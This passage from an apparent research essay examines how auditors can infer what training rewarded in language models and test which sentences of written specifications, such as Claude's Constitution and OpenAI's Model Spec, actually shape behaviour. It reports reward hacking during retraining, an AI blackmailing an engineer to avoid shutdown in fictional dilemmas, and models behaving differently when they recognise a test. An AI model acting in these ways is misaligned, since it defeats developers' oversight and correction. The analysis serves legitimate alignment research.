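Beigi and colleagues then split the score into a sum of readable features and look for features that are unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. They accept that other rewards would fit equally well, and aim only to explain how training changed the model. This limits what an audit can learn from the inferred reward. If the original model already avoided giving medical advice and training did not change that, the inferred reward will not reflect it, whatever the developer's stated objective.

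Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs of responses that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require the reward to score the trained model's response higher by a margin, and prove that this leaves a smaller set of possible rewards. But any reward that already scores the right response higher can meet the margin if we multiply it by a large enough number, so the requirement rules out smaller-scale versions of a reward but hardly any rankings. The experiments are better evidence for the method. Its rewards were closer to the true one by STARC distance than those of standard IRL, and retraining with them reduced toxicity more.

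### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by Bou, Patel and colleagues from the same group, is the most complete attempt at an audit of this kind. It infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. To get models with a known objective, Bou, Patel and colleagues first trained language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, with a KL penalty, to avoid text that a toxicity classifier scored badly. For each prompt, they collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and another from the original.

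The inference has four parts:

1. A frozen language model turns each continuation o into a list of features φ(o), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(o).
2. Before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero.
3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the trained model's continuation beats the original's, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution of the weights.
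4. The exact result has no convenient formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

They split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. They measured the remaining uncertainty with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. The two versions were about equally accurate at identifying which continuation came from the trained model (76.0% and 75.2%).

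Finally, they used the inferred rewards to retrain the original model. The model hacked the reward from round 1, avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from rounds 2 to 5, its continuations were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. This is the paper's most useful result because it shows that optimising an inferred reward can expose faults that accuracy on pairs might not reveal.

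The fall in the log-determinant is harder to interpret. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five batches. If both versions used the same pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation, which ran for another 3,000 optimisation steps in each round. If the single round used fewer pairs, some of the gap comes from the extra data.

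The gap is also smaller than it looks. The 1-billion-parameter model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each is a feature, a drop of 701 makes the typical weight's standard deviation about 16% smaller. On the same assumption, the 8-billion-parameter model's final value of −1,285 is spread over 4,096 features and averages −0.31 per feature, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. This weakens Bou and colleagues' reading of the −1,285 as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify.

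The distribution helped flag unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from the rest much better than a toxicity score did (about 0.87 versus about 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

The set-up made the audit easier than a real one would be in several ways. A weighted sum can't represent a reward for politeness that applies only when the user is upset, unless some feature already combines the two. The reward also depends on the continuation alone, so the same sentence gets the same score after any prompt. With 20 tokens and a single step, the model can't carry out a plan that is rewarded later. A second experiment, on helpfulness, used another known scoring model. If the reward were unknown, an auditor couldn't check that retraining matched it. They could still compare the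 retrained model with the audited one, but only on the prompts they thought to try, and many different rewards could produce a match on those prompts.

### Directions that the data never vary

Suppose the trained model's continuations contain less swearing and fewer insults than the original's, and in each pair the two fall by the same amount. An auditor can then infer the sum of the two weights from the pairs, but not how it divides between them. The developer might have penalised only swearing, only insults, or both.

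Exact Bayesian inference handles this correctly. If each of the two weights starts with a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2, which stays the same however many pairs the auditor collects. The log-determinant still falls, and can fall without limit, because the sum of the weights becomes more certain. A steady fall is therefore not evidence that the data can answer any particular question about the reward.

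*The Alignment Auditor* uses an approximation that treats the weights as independent, which can make the problem worse. Suppose there are enough pairs that, if the auditor knew one weight, the variance of the other would be 0.01. The approximation then gives each weight a variance of 0.01, and their difference a variance of 0.02 instead of 2. The auditor would be confident about how the penalty divides between swearing and insults, even though the data provide no evidence about this.

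Retraining wouldn't reveal the mistake either, as long as swearing and insults stayed correlated. The auditor needs prompts that separate the two, such as a request for a friendly message full of swearing and another for an insult in polite language.

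## Testing which parts of a written specification matter

An auditor can calculate how far apart two versions of a reward function are. Developers of language models also state objectives in prose, which gives the auditor no numbers to compare.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. They should be extremely helpful, but also honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay by someone at OpenAI, compares the document to a letter from Anthropic to the model.

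OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence when two conflict. A safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted overrides a default against abuse. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the Spec into 405 rules, with 190 at the highest of its five levels and 108 at the lowest.

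### From the page to the model

A sentence in one of these documents can affect a model's behaviour in several ways. Developers can use it as training text, so that the model learns to predict documents that contain or discuss it. They can also put it in the prompt, so that it is part of the model's input for every response.

Developers can also use a written specification as a grading standard. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises a response using one randomly chosen principle and then revises it. Developers then train a new model on the revisions, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. People who rate responses may also use the specification.

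Whether an edit changes behaviour depends partly on how the specification is used. If a developer draws a principle at random from a list of 58 for each criticism, writing one principle twice raises its share of the criticisms from 1 in 58 to 2 in 59, although the list means the same as before. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tested a language model that uses a list of principles to choose between responses, and found signs that repeating a principle can strengthen its effect when the model is biased against it.

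### Three ways to be inert

Some sentences in a specification can be removed without changing which of two responses a grader would prefer. In the Model Spec, for example, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise is about OpenAI's conduct, so someone using the Spec to grade two responses would reach the same verdict without it. We can test whether a sentence matters by having a grader compare many pairs of responses, once with the sentence in the document and once without it. Some of the pairs should be written so that the sentence is likely to change the verdict.

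Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, did something similar with whole principles. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations, applying 185 principles one at a time. They then looked at how the model's choices under different principles correlated, and dropped principles that were redundant or didn't clearly belong to any group, which left 14. Two principles that lead to the same choices in all 1,800 conversations may still lead to different choices in an unusual one.

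A sentence can also change how responses rank without changing which response the model gives in any case that arises. Stronger considerations may always outweigh the sentence, as with a dominated term, or the model may already do what it says, as with a slack constraint. OpenAI's advice to earlier models to show their work on difficult calculations is probably an example of the second case, because OpenAI reports that models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era.

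We can test whether a sentence in a specification matters by collecting realistic cases and counting how often deleting it changes which response best fits the whole document. If it never does, we can make the cases more extreme until it does, which shows how much circumstances would have to change before the sentence mattered.

Finally, training may not teach the model the content of the sentence. According to OpenAI, this can happen because training lags behind the text, because it can't cover every situation, or because a model learns to give the right outputs for unintended reasons.

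Kyrychenko and colleagues found apparent failures of this kind when they fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B compared the fine-tuned model's responses with the starting model's. On a principle about ethical sensitivity, the fine-tuned model won only 23% of the time, so training seems to have made it worse by that principle. But the judge was a small model and may have misapplied such an abstract standard.

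A quick way to test a sentence from the specification is to put it in the trained model's prompt. If the model's responses change in the intended direction, the model can follow the sentence, but training didn't teach it to do so unprompted. If nothing changes, the model may already be following the sentence, or it may be unable to.

### Why compliance is weak evidence

Most published tests measure whether models comply with a document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 49 statements from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, 46 from OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec and 23 from Google's 2022 rules for the Sparrow chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all, and 16 models from six developers answered them.

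For the main result, each company's model responded to the prompts for that company's document, and the same model judged the responses. The share that complied was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each had a different document and a different judge. They also don't measure how often the models complied in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and Anthropic has replaced the constitution.

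High compliance with a specification would not show that its sentences had any effect. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models complied well with OpenAI's Spec, and better overall than the other models. Anthropic presumably didn't train them on that Spec, so they must have learned the behaviour from something else, such as similar principles of Anthropic's own, human ratings or ordinary text. OpenAI's models could have learned it in the same way, and might comply just as well if OpenAI deleted the relevant sentences.

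OpenAI's own test has the same limitation. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the Spec that they call "load-bearing", meaning that each sets a standard worth testing. A clause can meet that definition without being decisive. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

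Guo and Wolfe point out that the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in scoring. But the older models also provide a baseline. If models trained before a clause existed comply with it 80% of the time, and models trained with it comply 82% of the time, the clause can't explain much of the compliance.

A model's compliance with its specification is more informative where companies' documents differ. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behave much alike, except that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor, as OpenAI's Model Spec stipulates. One participant in the essay's discussion was confident that current models are more similar than the differences between the two documents suggest.

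Under the version of the Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested, a refusal should typically be one sentence, with no preaching. OpenAI's models also did well on this, while most others did badly, including Anthropic's, whose refusals were often long. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's guidance, or whatever training went with it, affected its models' refusals. OpenAI changed this guidance in September 2025, so we could check whether its models' refusals changed afterwards, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

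In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should describe how they get models to follow their specifications and how closely the models follow them. Outsiders could then at least identify sentences in the specification that training never used.

Compliance scores also depend on how the judge reads the sentence. Under the Spec's policy on imminent harm, the assistant should try to prevent the harm, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant for giving instructions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording and missed the policy's purpose, which was to prevent harm. If a developer had used these verdicts as a reward, the models could have learned to withhold CPR instructions in an emergency.

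### Cases where values conflict

When every consideration favours the same response, the response tells us nothing about their relative weights. Suppose an internet company serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and asks a model whether to charge rural customers less. Advice to charge them less scores 5 for social equity and 3 for business effectiveness, while advice to charge everyone the same scores 1 and 5. If the model adds the business score to w times the equity score, it recommends lower rural prices when

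5w + 3 > w + 5,

which means when w is above 0.5. If one response had scored higher on both counts, the model would have chosen it for any positive w. Conflicts with different stakes narrow down w, just as cups with different odds narrowed down tea's utility.

The pricing question comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They started with a list of about 3,300 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and generated over 300,000 queries that each set two values against each other. They gave the queries to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Judges, mostly Claude models, scored each response from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it).

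At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 cases. In over 70,000, the models diverged much more, with some favouring a value that others opposed. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for equity, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

All five OpenAI models tested violated the Spec 5 to 13 times as often on the queries where models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the violations to contradictions and ambiguities in the text. The three models that judged compliance often disagreed about what the text required. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

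Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a fault in the text. The disagreement may come from differences in training, and a contradiction that all models resolve the same way produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that training data and other influences probably contribute to the disagreement.

Xie and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions in the Spec. They asked a language model to find pairs of rules with the same authority and describe a situation in which both apply but no response can satisfy both. It reported 13 candidates, and a manual check confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on some code and wants only the code back, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule is that the model shouldn't make changes the user didn't ask for, and the other is that code meant to be run should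 have no syntax errors. A model can follow both rules on most requests, so its behaviour doesn't show which has more weight. Here it has to break one, and the Spec doesn't determine which, so the weight must come from somewhere else.

If a model gives its values stable weights, its choices in some conflicts should predict its choices in others. A researcher writing on the Alignment Forum as Tim tested this on 43,960 of the stress-test questions, each of which set two values against each other. Tim used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each value's strength for each language model, adjusting for questions worded to favour one side. The strengths were estimated from 90% of the questions and used to predict the winning values in the other 10%. Averaged over 50 random splits, accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 85.6%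 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63.9% for GPT-4o.

Low accuracy could mean that the weights vary with context, or that many of the values are about equally strong. Tim found that Grok-4 ranked "dramatic craft" 7.10 above "narrative restraint", which implies it would favour dramatic craft 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was 1.73, which implies 85%. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the rankings predicted the stronger value more often than chance for each of four models, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. That test used only twenty pairs of values.

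The rankings didn't help much in predicting refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values a model ranked highly, but across all models this didn't make refusals less common. Grok-4 refused one set of rewritten requests less often, though that could be due to chance. Tim suggests that training may have instilled something like hard rules on refusals, which override other values. If so, weights measured on ordinary trade-offs would not reveal those rules.

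Even an accurate ranking of a model's values doesn't show which sentence in the specification, if any, gave a value its weight. To find that out, researchers have to change the training.

### Training on a constitution

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, they trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. When the set of documents and stories was large and carefully made, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas, so the model had generalised.

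This shows that training on a large body of text inspired by a constitution can change behaviour, but not that the constitution's own sentences caused the change. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might have been enough. To find out, they would need a comparison model trained on equally good stories unrelated to the constitution.

A second experiment used the constitution as a grading standard. Kutasov and colleagues created conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. But omitting that step removed both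 the constitution and the chance to revise, so we don't know how much a rewrite without the constitution would have lowered the rate.

For comparison, training the model on about 30 million tokens of dilemmas much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. This complicates the idea that a sentence in a specification has no effect if it never changes which of two responses is ranked higher. An explanation of why a rule exists might not change any grader's verdict, but training on it could still change how the model applies the rule in new situations.

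A model may also learn to recite a constitution without following it. Among Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less. But the models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A sentence in a constitution might therefore have less effect on behaviour when the model isn't called Claude.

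To test whether later training would erase these effects, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The advantage from the constitutional documents remained. The researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

### Deleting one sentence

The closest thing to a deletion experiment is Kyrychenko and colleagues' comparison of two constitutions. They fine-tuned one model on all 58 principles and another on a subset of 15:

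| Measure | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Unnecessary caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Average win rate against the starting model, over all 58 principles | 0.455 | 0.459 |

Removing 43 of the 58 principles made little difference to most of these measures. One of the deleted principles called for caution about medical advice. Judged by that principle, the model trained with it beat the starting model 62.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the model trained without it. With 300 test prompts, a difference this small could easily be chance. The deletion also gave each remaining principle more influence, since a random draw from 15 picks it almost four times as often as a draw from 58.

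A proper test of a single sentence would go further. Take the rule about leaving parts of a text unchanged unless the user asks for changes. The experimenter would prepare several versions of the document:

- the original;
- one without the rule;
- one with the rule reversed, so that the model should correct any errors it notices;
- one with the rule reworded but its meaning unchanged;
- one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place.

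They would then repeat the training process for each version, with the same starting model, data budget and settings. If the document guides critiques, rewrites or grades, they would have to produce these again too, because editing the document doesn't change training data it has already shaped. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, because two models trained on the same text will differ somewhat, and the effect of the deletion has to be distinguishable from that variation. The *Alignment Auditor* compared models before and after training, which can't isolate the effect of a single sentence.

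The test prompts should include cases where only the rule being tested applies, cases where it conflicts with another rule, and cases where it is irrelevant. The experimenter should write the scoring rules in advance and hide from the judge which version of the model produced each response. If the judge used the edited documents instead, the standard would change along with the model. Detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 70% takes about 300 prompts for each version, and detecting a fall to 78% takes about 6,500. Averaging out the variation between training runs requires more runs, not more prompts.

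Tests also need to control for how the prompts are worded. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) measured which principles 27 models favour, using 21 wordings. It presented the options in both orders and counted a choice only if the model made it both times. Averaging over all 21 wordings reduced the error from 0.16 for a single wording to 0.035. The prompts should also resemble real use, because researchers at Anthropic warn that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

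Deleting and reversing the rule together are more informative than deleting it alone:

| Deleting the rule | Reversing the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes behaviour | changes behaviour | the rule is decisive |
| no change | changes behaviour | something else already produces the behaviour |
| no change | no change | training doesn't carry the rule into the model, or no test prompt makes it matter |

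If neither edit changes anything, the experimenter can put the original and reversed rules in the prompt in turn and run the same tests. If behaviour now differs, the test prompts were adequate and the problem lies in the training. It would be wise to reverse a safety rule only in a small model that nobody will release, although a small model may respond to the text differently from a large one.

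An experimenter can use much less compute by skipping the training and deleting the sentence from a document in the prompt, but this tests only the sentence's effect in a prompt. A model that had already learned the rule in training would keep following it, so the experimenter would need a model that hadn't been trained on the rule.

The main objection to testing sentences one at a time is that the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose two sentences both discourage medical advice, and a model avoids giving it 90% of the time when the specification includes either or both, but only 50% of the time when it includes neither. Deleting each sentence separately would suggest that neither has any effect, and a developer who then removed both would see the rate fall to 50%. An exception to a rule, by contrast, has an effect only when the rule is present.

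With 405 rules there are 81,810 pairs, far too many to train a model for each. Xie and colleagues faced the same number when looking for contradictions, and reduced it by sorting related rules into 32 groups of 5 to 26. An experimenter could delete a whole group first and test the rules within it only if behaviour changed, but this will miss interactions between rules that nobody thought were related. The experimenter could also leave out a random half of the rules in each training run, then estimate how much each rule changes behaviour on average across the runs. That average can still miss a pair of rules that cancel each other out.
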